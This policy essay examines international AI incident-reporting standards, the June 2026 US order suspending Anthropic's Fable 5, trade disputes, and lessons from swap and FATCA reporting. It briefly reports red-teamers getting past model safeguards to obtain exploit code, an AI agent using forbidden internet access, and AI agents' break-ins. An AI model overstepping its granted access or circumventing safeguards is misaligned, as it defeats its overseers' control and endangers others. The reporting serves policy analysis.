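The British and American institutes went further in late 2024, when they tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They could do this because Anthropic agreed to it. Both found that they could usually get around the safeguards they tested, and they published a joint report afterwards.

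### Evian, Geneva, New York and Paris

G7 leaders met at Evian in France in June 2026, days after the US order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. According to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*, President Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models but described the order as "strictly nationalist". The order created a problem for the shared standards because joint testing requires foreign officials to have access to a model, and the order barred them. A rule that only required Anthropic to report would not have interfered with the tests.

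Three weeks later, on 6 and 7 July, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. In its speech there, published as EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU noted that this was the first dedicated meeting on the subject for all UN members. It said that recent events had shown the importance of "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness", but it did not ask for a common reporting duty. It put the most emphasis on the UN's new scientific panel, which is supposed to give governments an agreed set of facts, and said that the political debate on AI was outpacing the evidence.

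Leaders became more specific after the summer's AI agent incidents. In September, Norway and Finland promoted a statement in New York that calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It calls on governments to coordinate common standards and strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

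The first list of signatories, dated 21 September, had leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the number at 21 countries a day later. Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore signed. The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not, so the statement lacked the two countries that build most frontier models and three of the allies most vocal about them. South Korea, which has a reporting law in force, was also missing from the first list.

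Not signing is weak evidence of disagreement. Seven weeks later, France hosted a meeting with a very similar aim, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, making nine governments, and omits Japan's Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Neither list includes Germany or the Commission, although both had signed in September.

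The wording was also still changing. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management", while the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text add verification to that list. The difference may only reflect a late correction.

The Paris text covers reporting in more detail than the year's other declarations. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers commit to disclosing capabilities, limits and known risks. The language on incidents is weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, loss-of-control incidents and warning signs of serious harm. They will explore whether a mechanism for this would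 help and what it would cover.

If put into practice, that would close much of the gap that the summer's incidents exposed. OpenAI and Hugging Face signed the declaration, but Google and Meta did not. An agent with forbidden internet access, like the one an OpenAI team noticed in late May, is a plausible example of a warning sign, and the text does not require that anyone be hurt first or that the model be on sale. But the declaration does not name an office to receive the warning or set a time limit. Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks teeth.

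### Washington, Beijing and London

The US government objects in principle to international control of AI, which is a broader objection than one to forms or deadlines. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", and he repeated the point at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. That same month, the General Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

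The US still cooperates on its own terms. Its AI institute stayed in the testing network after the Commerce Department renamed the institute in 2025 and also tasked it with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussion, though the US did not sign. In November the US and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. That agreement is meant to keep technology from a rival, and it might make officials more reluctant to share technical reports abroad.

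The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that the President had turned down the idea of working with China, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, and had instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies.

China's government says it wants more international governance, and in July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. Qiao and colleagues likewise want countries to coordinate their safety tests, verification and incident reports. China would give up little by supporting such plans while the US blocks them, so its support has not yet been seriously tested, for example by a request for a Chinese laboratory's records.

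The UK hopes to bring both countries into one agreement when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September that he would seek common global principles and standards to secure the transparency and access that governments need (B.T., *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*, 2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that nations should "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also read from a letter he had received the day before from the AI Security Institute, which warned that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

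The planned Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to seek the agreement before passing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. Negotiating first would spare Britain from having to defend a domestic reporting form or threshold, but if the talks drag on, British officials will keep relying on developers' goodwill.

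Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of both the US and China. The G20 includes both, unlike the G7 or the testing network. But it usually works by consensus, so an agreement there may well be vaguer than the Paris text.

### Principle, content and readers

| Instrument | Who takes part | Binding? | What it covers | Who reads the result |
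|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code and OECD questionnaire | G7 and EU; 20 organisations in the first round | No | Capabilities, limits, tests, risk policies, incidents | The public; otherwise open |
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies | No | Safety framework; further detail in private | The public; home governments and other trusted actors |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify | Yes, once in force | Governments' own compliance | The other parties |
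| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation | No | Procedures for meeting reporting duties | The auditor |
| Testing network | Ten founding members | No | Joint test methods and results | Participating institutes; the public in part |
| September call | 21 countries and the Commission | No | Serious incidents | Open |
| Paris Call | Nine governments and at least nine companies | No | Evaluation findings, known risks, incidents, warning signs | The public if not sensitive; otherwise open |

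The allies largely agree on the principle of incident reporting. The EU, the UK, Japan and Canada have all endorsed it more than once, and three American states have made it law. The US federal government is the exception, but it mainly objects to an international body with authority over American companies. It could accept the principle and still refuse every institution that the other governments propose for it.

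Reporting content overlaps in some areas but not others. The same published safety framework could be used for California, the Seoul commitments and the OECD questionnaire with little rewriting. The EU and the OECD define incidents in nearly the same way. Test results are not yet comparable, though the joint exercises have shown what information a comparable result would have to include. Only the EU requires notice of a training run, so there is no shared content for it.

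The standards barely agree on who should receive reports, apart from public documents. Suppose an American developer that sells its new model in France and Japan finds that the model gives dangerous help with a pathogen. Under the Seoul commitments, it should give the details to a trusted actor, most obviously the US government. Under the EU's Code, it gives the AI Office a model report. Japan belongs to the G7, the testing network and the Paris Call, but none of them entitles it to more than the public version.

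Many governments would also have trouble handling a shared report. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In the rest, a warning from abroad might end up in an inbox for tips from the public, as OpenAI's email to Australia did.

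## Does acting alone undermine a common standard?

The shared standards contain so little about training reports that a national rule can hardly contradict them. But a government that writes its own rule now could still make a common one harder to agree on later. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments that write rules separately choose different definitions.
2. Once companies and agencies have adapted to those definitions, changing them is costly.
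3. Other governments see a rule they had no part in as pressure or a sign of distrust.
4. A common standard therefore becomes less likely, or weaker if it comes.

Few people make the whole argument. SIIA (2024) came close to making the first half when it asked BIS for flexibility because foreign requirements were "still in the formative stage". It did not suggest that the rule would offend anyone abroad.

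The premise about distrust comes mostly from a dispute over access to American models. In *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen*, Klos and Dassen (2026) asked the Dutch parliament to declare that the availability of AI must not depend on other countries' unilateral decisions. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, leading voices said the American export controls of June 2026 had backfired and pushed allies away. It is less clear that allies would react the same way to a demand for information.

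### How one number spread

Legislators have often copied an existing definition. President Biden's order of October 2023 used a threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs, and BIS kept it in its 2024 proposal, as Mondaq noted. BIS used the same threshold in its January 2025 export control on model weights. President Trump revoked Biden's order that month, but California put the number into SB 53 eight months later, and New York and Illinois followed. South Korea's enforcement decree also uses it, and its drafters may well have borrowed it.

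Legislators probably adopt an existing threshold because companies already know how to measure themselves against it and nobody has to defend a new figure.

Rules with the same compute threshold can still cover different models. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the export control exempted models whose weights were already public, as well as closed models less powerful than the best public ones, even if training used more than 10^26 operations. A company that published the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have had to report the training run under the 2024 proposal, but would not have needed a licence to export the weights.

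The EU's negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, a few weeks after Biden's order, so they presumably knew the American number and chose a different one to cover more models. A joint committee would have faced the same disagreement. It might have found a compromise or ended up with no number at all, like the governments that promised common risk thresholds in Seoul.

New York is the clearest case of separate rules growing more alike. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes how much New York's bill first differed from California's. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. That version covered companies above a threshold of $100 million in annual compute spending. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and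 $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk. They added a transparency report, removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

The bill thus became more like California's within months, but also weaker. Harmonisation may not always help people who want strict rules. But Hochul might have vetoed the original bill, which would have left New York with no law.

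The federal government objected to states acting on their own. The White House issued an executive order threatening states with lawsuits and the loss of some federal funds over AI laws it considered excessive, but Illinois passed its law anyway.

### The Brussels and California effects

Two theories from political science and law predict that acting alone can create a common standard. The political scientist David Vogel described the "California effect" in the 1990s, using car emissions as the main example. California set stricter limits than the rest of the United States, and its market was too big for carmakers to give up. Once they had built cleaner cars for California, they had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere, and other states copied California's limits.

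The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls a similar process that starts in the EU the "Brussels effect." She argues that EU rules spread when the market is large, regulators can enforce the rules, the rules are strict, and companies can't escape them by moving, because the rules depend on where the customers are. Following the European rule everywhere must also cost companies less than making a separate version for Europe. Sometimes companies then apply the rule worldwide, or other governments write it into their own laws.

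The condition about separate versions matters most for AI reports. A developer trains a model once for the whole world, so the tests it runs for Europe apply to the model everyone else uses. A report is much easier to confine to Europe, because the developer can send it only to the AI Office. The theory therefore predicts that European testing practices will spread further than the European duty to give notice of a training run. State law in America is consistent with this so far. No state requires such notice, though all three require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

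The texts of the New York and Illinois laws show California's influence. But these states belong to one country, share a legal tradition, and regulate mostly the same companies. National governments copy each other less readily, and the only thing they seem to have copied from one another is the number 10^26.

Both effects also leave other countries with little say. A standard that spreads by copying is written by the first mover and suits its industry and courts. This is a minor drawback for a government that cares mainly about having some common rule, but to one that wanted to help write the rule, it looks much like the pressure described in the third premise.

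### What is costly to change

New York changed its text before any company had filed a report under it, so the change is little evidence of how hard it is to revise a rule already in use.

Thresholds should be easy to change because drafters expected them to become outdated. BIS (2024) planned to update its technical conditions as the technology advanced. The European Commission can amend the threshold of 10^25 without a new law. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that under SB 53, California's Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions and may align them with national and international standards.

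The cost of switching is probably modest for companies. Even if reporting took several times as long as BIS estimated, as industry groups argued it would, the expense would be small compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

Institutions are harder to change than definitions. New York's new office will be funded partly by fees from the large developers it oversees, which gives its officials a reason to keep their own reporting forms. Secrecy rules are also hard to rewrite, because companies hand over information on the understanding that the recipient will not share it. The second premise is therefore weak for definitions but stronger for rules on who receives a report and who else may read it.

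The American case also shows that a national rule can be too easy to undo. The Institute for Law & AI judged in 2024 that reporting requirements were "here to stay" unless the next administration scrapped them, which it did on its first day. Other governments have little reason to build a common standard around a rule that may be gone after an election.

### Eighteen days in June

The biggest test of the third premise came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to find and fix security flaws.

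Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. About a day of hurried exchanges followed.

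On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred foreigners from accessing either model without a licence, and it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the government had so far described its evidence only verbally.

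Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

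Allied governments found out at the same time as everyone else. The state secretary for economic affairs and climate told the Dutch parliament on 31 August that the government had received no advance notice (Aerdts, 2026). Britain was not exempt, although its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release.

Anthropic's history with the government made the June order harder for outsiders to interpret. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, after it sought limits on how the military could use its models. Rasser writes that some would call the order retaliation, though his own argument does not depend on that claim. An ally that got no explanation from Washington couldn't tell whether the order was a security measure or part of a domestic dispute.

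### How Europe reacted

The public reacted quickly and from across the political spectrum. Newman reported that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, called for cooperation on 15 June and said that Europe was an economic opportunity rather than a security risk. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists politicians who demanded "AI sovereignty", from Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party, to the far-right leaders Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders. Martindale's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026) reports that Canadian leaders also voiced alarm.

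The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* described the suspension as the moment a much-discussed American "kill switch" became real. Within a week, more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the controls.

The considered response was milder. Aerdts accepted that Europe had no model of comparable quality and said this made building up European capacity more urgent. But Aerdts judged that losing one model would have little direct effect on Dutch competitiveness, because good alternatives remained, including open models close to the best. The Dutch government also maintained that private investors should pay for Europe's planned "gigafactories", which are very large AI computing centres. It expressed only conditional interest in a French and German project to build frontier models.

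The Dutch government also plans to work with EU partners and like-minded "middle powers" to secure access to the models Europe lacks. In July the Commission published a plan to strengthen its own ability to evaluate models and arrange secure access to them. So European governments responded both by trying to depend less on Washington and by asking it for a more reliable arrangement.

### What an access ban can show about reporting

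The June order restricted access, including for allied governments and companies. It did not require Anthropic to provide any information, so it is weak evidence about how allies would treat a reporting rule. A rule like the 2024 proposal would have taken nothing from allied governments or companies, and would have put most of the work on American firms.

The episode is better evidence about the value of giving allies notice. Nothing in the public record suggests that warning a few close allies on 12 June would have made the order less effective, since it took effect at once. The American government lost goodwill by not warning them, and a government that introduces a reporting rule can avoid this by telling its partners first.

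The order also treated allies like everyone else. Only 17 months earlier, in January 2025, the same agency had issued a unilateral export control with an exception for companies headquartered in certain allied countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

Cooperation continued after the June order. The German Marshall Fund found that trust between American and European cybersecurity specialists remained strong because of their years of joint operations. In the following months, allied governments signed two declarations supporting common work on AI incidents. The AI agents' break-ins that summer probably did more to prompt the declarations than the export controls did, but distrust of Washington clearly did not prevent them. The US, which had acted alone in June, signed neither declaration.

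The dispute did lead to some reporting. Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious ways to bypass its safeguards, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. It hoped this could help provide "a template for effective global coordination", but it announced no matching promises to other governments. If other developers make similar deals, allies may get safety information about American models only when the US government chooses to share it. Such a private arrangement could divide allies more than a published national rule would, because they would have no text to copy and no office to contact.

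### Trade pressure on European and Korean rules

The United States also criticizes other countries' unilateral rules. Its main tool against them is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate foreign practices it considers unfair and respond with tariffs or other measures.

The dispute is mostly about digital taxes and the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms. In one exchange, USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European services and named companies that had done well in the American market. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists Mistral AI among them, with the software company SAP and the delivery company DHL. Mistral is one of the few European companies that build large general-purpose models, so carrying out the threat would also have affected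 frontier AI.

South Korea has faced similar demands. In its trade deal with Washington, it promised not to discriminate against American companies in digital services policy, according to ITIF (2026). The Korea Times (2026) reported in April that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer wanted "outcomes" from Korea, Australia and the EU, and had possible Section 301 actions in draft. USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* also lists a petition about Korea's treatment of Coupang, an online retailer listed in the US.

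The conflict with Europe intensified in July. USTR said an EU fine on Google created uncertainty for the transatlantic trade deal (Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026)). President Trump then announced an investigation into EU trade practices and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies (CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026)). ITIF (2026) welcomed the announcement and called the European measures "discriminatory attacks against U.S. technology firms".

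The latest formal step came in November, when USTR (2026) ruled against 14 economies over excess capacity in manufacturing, not over digital rules or AI reports. It proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026).

These disputes support the third premise better than the June order does, because they are about regulation. American officials treat some foreign rules as hostile, and they object most to rules that fall mainly on American companies and lead to large fines. The EU's AI Act fits that description fairly well. It applies equally to Mistral, but most frontier developers are American, and its fines can be very large. A duty to send the Commission a short notice is unlikely to start a trade dispute by itself. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic for failing to report might, especially if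 the two sides were already arguing about tariffs.

Trade pressure might also produce a poor common standard, if the EU or Korea weakened its rules to match what the US government would tolerate.

### The case for going first

The opposite argument is that governments need national rules before they can negotiate international ones. Negotiators can't judge whether to accept a proposed threshold without knowing how many companies it would cover, and BIS's estimate for its own thresholds ranged from zero to fifteen. Reports on actual training runs would show how many companies a threshold covered and how often it needed to change.

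Groups that disagreed about the details of the BIS proposal still saw a need for information. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, said it was essential that the federal government learn enough to prepare for threats. The Future of Life Institute wanted a clearer view of who was developing the most powerful systems, and where. Even the Center for Data Innovation, which opposed compute thresholds, started from the view that "knowledge is power". All three were concerned with American policy rather than diplomacy, but negotiators would need much the same information.

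Governments also need staff who can interpret the reports. An agency learns which questions are useful by asking them, and companies learn what it takes to answer them honestly. For testing, Rasser wants Congress to create a permanent agency to review the security risks of frontier models. He sees it as a path to mutual recognition, in which each country accepts the other's tests. A country without a trusted testing process of its own has little to offer in such an exchange.

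A government also has less credibility when it asks other countries to impose a duty on their companies that its own companies do not have. Britain is testing whether this can work, since it hopes to negotiate an international agreement before it passes an AI law.

The most persuasive part of the case for acting alone is that a government that waits for a common standard often gets none. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) recalls that two large transatlantic efforts, a trade treaty and then a joint council on trade and technology, ended in "different states of failure after reams of meetings". ITIF uses this history to argue for retaliation, but it is also a reason not to delay national safety rules until allies agree. The German Marshall Fund thinks existing international export-control groups are too slow for AI because they decide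 by consensus. Since 2023, governments have endorsed incident reporting several times without setting a shared deadline.

There are two good objections to going first. The first is that facts are useful in a negotiation only if officials may share them, and the 2024 proposal would have kept American reports inside the US government except in narrow circumstances, though officials might still have been able to share totals and trends. The second is that expertise doesn't guarantee cooperation. In June 2026, the US government had one of the world's most experienced testing institutes and still issued an order that surprised its allies.

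### When a national rule helps and when it harms

A national rule is most likely to help a common standard when other governments can copy it and its own officials can revise it. SB 53 did well in both respects. Partners also accept a rule more easily if it applies first to the country's own developers, if they hear about it in advance, and if it lets officials share reports with governments that protect those reports equally well.

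By these tests, the 2024 BIS proposal would have been a reasonable first draft with a serious flaw in its secrecy terms. The EU's AI Act is better on sharing, because it allows exchanges with foreign regulators under a suitable arrangement, but it is more exposed to trade retaliation. The June order would fail almost every test. A reporting rule written in the same spirit, such as one that made companies report to Washington and forbade them to tell anyone else, probably would too.

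The effect of acting alone also depends heavily on whether a common text already exists. No common text covers notice of training runs, so a country that introduces a duty to give notice isn't departing from an agreed standard, and it gives later negotiators a working example. For incidents, the OECD already had a definition when the American states chose a much narrower one. The states may have had good domestic reasons, but each further country that invents its own definition makes incident reports harder to compare.

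## Financial reporting: how foreign secrecy laws were overcome

In 2010, the US Congress passed two reporting laws that foreign banks could not always obey without breaking secrecy laws at home. The Dodd-Frank Act required reports on swaps, a type of financial contract. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) required reports on bank accounts that Americans held abroad. The United States acted first in both fields, and common international reporting forms came later. Regulators removed most of the legal barriers to swap reports within eight years, but the EU's highest court has yet to rule on whether FATCA reports are lawful.

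### Swaps and the names of clients

In a swap, two parties agree to exchange payments that depend on variables such as an interest rate, a currency or the price of oil. Before 2008 these were mostly private contracts, so when the financial crisis came, regulators couldn't see how much the large banks owed each other. In September 2009 the G20 leaders agreed that firms should report such contracts to trade repositories, central databases for regulators. Dodd-Frank made this American law. Section 727 requires firms to report every swap, and section 728 required the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main US swaps regulator, to set standards for the reports.

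The CFTC wanted each party to be identified by a standard code called a legal entity identifier. When a bank trades with a client, the bank usually files the report, so it has to identify the client. In some countries that could break a privacy, bank secrecy or blocking law. Until 2016, for example, Switzerland's criminal code required a Swiss bank to get permission from a federal authority before reporting to a foreign repository under foreign rules, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on OTC Derivatives Trade Reporting* (2015).

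On 3 December 2012 the industry's trade association, ISDA (2012), told the CFTC that its members were in an "untenable position". They could break the American rule or risk foreign penalties, including criminal ones. The staff of the CFTC (2012) answered four days later with a no-action letter, which leaves a rule unchanged but promises not to recommend enforcement. It let a bank leave out the client's identity on four conditions:

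- Outside lawyers had advised in writing that foreign law forbade the disclosure, or that it could make the bank liable and there was a material risk of a lawsuit.
- The bank had tried to get the client's consent or the foreign regulator's permission, and kept proof of this.
- It reported the rest of the required data, with a marker in place of the client's code to show that privacy law was the reason for the omission.
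- It would replace the markers with the real codes within 30 days after the permission ended.

The letter was due to expire on 30 June 2013, but the staff had to keep extending the relief, as Willkie's *CFTC Staff Removes Key Roadblocks to Foreign Data Privacy No Action Relief* (2017) recounts. By 2018 the relief had no fixed end date, and the marker had become a pseudonym unique to each hidden client. The CFTC could then see, for example, that a bank had ten swaps with the same client without knowing who the client was.

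Masking the counterparty's name in a swap report was a good stopgap because the size, type and date of the trade still help a regulator measure the market. Its main weakness was that banks had a reason to overstate the legal obstacles to disclosing the name. The CFTC asked for a lawyer's opinion, but the Financial Stability Board found that some other regulators had relied mainly on what the firms told them.

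### Which barriers were real

The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulation among 24 countries and the EU. Its 2015 review found barriers to foreign reporting in many of them, but firms could overcome most with the consent of the client or an authority. A bank that can get consent can obey both countries' laws, so many of these cases were not strictly conflicts of law. Mexico was a harder case because it did not let domestic firms report trades made in Mexico directly to a foreign repository it had not recognised.

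France was unusually clear in confirming to the Board that the blocking law at issue in *Aérospatiale* does not apply to regular reports under a foreign reporting regime. The law should therefore not stop a routine notice of a training run either.

The Financial Stability Board's members agreed to remove the barriers by June 2018 and to end masking by the end of that year. Countries that required a client's consent had to let the client give it once for all future trades. The Board's *Trade reporting legal barriers* (2018) reports that all but three of the 25 members had done this. Mexico still had a barrier that consent could not remove. Saudi Arabia required approval from its monetary authority and had not said publicly that approval would be given. China said it had no barriers, but some firms disagreed.

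Five members still allowed masking: Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United States. Firms there had masked between 0.1% and 3.4% of open trades, though one repository had a rate of 11% for contracts based on shares.

These figures probably overstate the success a little. The Board counted a barrier as solved if the client could give standing consent, even if the client never did. ISDA objected that collecting consent was a burden and said governments should abolish the requirement. Banks said that inactive clients often had little reason to reply, and that sovereign wealth funds, which invest money for governments, would not consent. Some firms told the Board that they masked trades reported under EU rules because of secrecy laws in 54 jurisdictions. The EU, which does not allow masking, had reported a masking rate of zero.

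### The clause no regulator would sign

Dodd-Frank also made it hard for other regulators to see the American data. Before a repository could give them access, they had to agree in writing to keep the data confidential and to indemnify the repository and the CFTC, which meant paying their costs if anyone sued over the information.

Congress meant the indemnification clause to protect the repositories, but public authorities generally can't promise to pay an unknown sum at an unknown date. In the House debate recorded in *Swap Data Repository and Clearinghouse Indemnification Correction Act of 2015* (Congressional Record, 2015), one member explained that many countries have no legal concept of indemnification. Another said that the regulators had no authority to pay future legal expenses. The clause also applied to other American agencies.

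The indemnity requirement caused particular trouble in Canada, where firms reported to repositories based in the United States. The Ontario Securities Commission had registered those repositories, so a 2012 CFTC interpretation allowed it to see the Canadian data without signing an indemnity. The Bank of Canada had not registered them, so it could not directly access records of the Canadian market unless it signed one.

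Hardly anyone defended the clause, but repealing it took years. The House Committee on Financial Services recommended repeal in its 2012 report on the *Swap Data Repository and Clearinghouse Indemnification Correction Act of 2012*. The House passed a similar bill by 420 votes to two in the next Congress. The repeal became law on 4 December 2015 as part of a transport act. Giancarlo (2015), in *Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo on Enactment of the FAST Act*, called the clause "a major flaw" that had prevented regulators from sharing data internationally.

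The CFTC then took until June 2018 to change its own rules. The CFTC's *Amendments to the Swap Data Access Provisions of Part 49* (2018) notes that no authority had ever signed the required agreement. The new rules retain the promise of confidentiality and require a foreign regulator to show that the data it wants falls within its jurisdiction. The repository must provide access within 180 days of receiving the signed confidentiality arrangement.

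The EU had a similar obstacle. If a country had its own repositories, its regulators could get direct access to EU data only after the country had signed an international agreement with the EU. Some American agencies said they might need treaty-making authority for such an agreement. The EU never signed one, and in 2017 the Commission proposed dropping the requirement.

For several years, American and European officials promised to share data on terms their counterparts could hardly accept. Changing the terms did not guarantee that anyone would use the data. In 2018 only a few repositories had given foreign authorities direct access, and some repositories said that no foreign authority had started the process.

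### Common codes and substituted compliance

Regulators also found that they couldn't easily combine the reports they had. Suppose a New York bank and a Paris bank enter a $100 million swap. The New York bank reports it to an American repository and the Paris bank to a European one. A regulator who adds the two databases together will count $200 million unless both reports carry the same code for the trade.

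The Financial Stability Board urged its members in 2015 to adopt three codes to identify each party, each trade and each type of product. International bodies published guidance on the trade and product codes in 2017 and on a common set of data fields in 2018. The CFTC began to require the new fields in December 2022, and the EU followed in April 2024. The common fields arrived more than a decade after the duty to report, so regulators had to rebuild working systems around them.

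Some regulators hoped to avoid double reporting through equivalence, also called substituted compliance, in which one authority decides that compliance with a foreign rule satisfies its own. EU reporting law overrides national secrecy laws, so once the Commission accepts a foreign reporting rule as equivalent, barriers in French, Dutch or Spanish law no longer prevent a bank from reporting under it. This applies only if at least one party to the trade is based in the foreign country and, where the report goes to a foreign repository, the EU has recognised that repository.

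The CFTC's *Interpretive Guidance and Policy Statement Regarding Compliance With Certain Swap Regulations* set out a process for comparing foreign rules with American ones. In December 2013 the agency accepted many of the rules of six jurisdictions on matters such as risk management and record-keeping. But it would accept a foreign rule on reporting to repositories only if it had direct access to the data in the foreign repository. In the meantime, its staff gave temporary relief.

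This caution makes sense. If Japan's rules make a bank manage its risks well, the United States benefits even if no American official sees the bank's files. But a report to a Japanese repository helps the CFTC only if the CFTC can read it. Substituted compliance for reports therefore depends on an agreement to share them.

### FATCA and the threat of a 30% tax

The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so it wants to know about their accounts abroad. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) requires foreign banks to find their American customers and report their accounts. If a bank refuses, anyone in the United States who pays it American interest or dividends must withhold 30% of the payment. A bank that received $200 million of such income a year would lose $60 million. The US does not have to sue the bank or persuade a foreign court, because the American payer withholds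 the money before it reaches the bank.

The 30% tax gave international banks a strong reason to comply, because few could do without American shares and government bonds. But bank secrecy or data protection law prohibited many of them from sending customers' details to a foreign tax office.

Governments solved this by changing who sends the data. In February 2012 the United States announced a joint approach with France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK, which became a model agreement that summer. Under the usual version, the process has four steps:

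1. The partner country passes a law that requires its banks to identify American customers.
2. The banks report those customers' accounts to their own tax authority.
3. That authority sends the data to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) once a year.
4. The United States treats the banks as compliant and does not withhold the 30%.

The bank now follows a domestic law that overrides its duty of secrecy to the customer, and its government sends the data to the US government under a treaty or similar agreement. Switzerland and Japan chose a second version, in which banks report directly to the IRS with their government's approval. More than 100 jurisdictions have made one of these two kinds of agreement.

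Belgium signed a FATCA agreement with the United States in April 2014. PPC Land's *CJEU takes on FATCA* (2026) lists what Belgium sends: the customer's name, address, date of birth and tax number, the account number, the year-end balance, and income such as interest and dividends. Belgium sends this for every account the agreement covers, whether or not anyone suspects the customer of evading tax.

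The agreements gave partner countries less information than they gave the United States. Under the reciprocal version, the United States sends partners some information on their residents' American accounts, mainly interest and dividends, but not the balances. It also promised to seek laws that would make the exchange equal. According to Colliander (2026), in *Spanien vill luckra upp GDPR*, the Belgian data protection authority found in 2025 that the United States was not sending equivalent data back.

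### A standard its first mover did not join

Once governments had built systems to report Americans' accounts to Washington, they could use much the same systems to exchange account data with each other. In 2014 the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard, which follows the FATCA agreements closely. Banks identify customers who are tax residents of another participating country and report their accounts to the local tax authority, which passes the data to the customer's home country in a common electronic format. The first exchanges were in 2017, and more than 100 jurisdictions now take part.

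Countries joined the standard without the threat of a 30% tax because they received data as well as sending it, and because the G20 and EU pressed countries that stayed out, including by threatening to blacklist them. FATCA had also already overcome much of the political resistance to automatic reporting.

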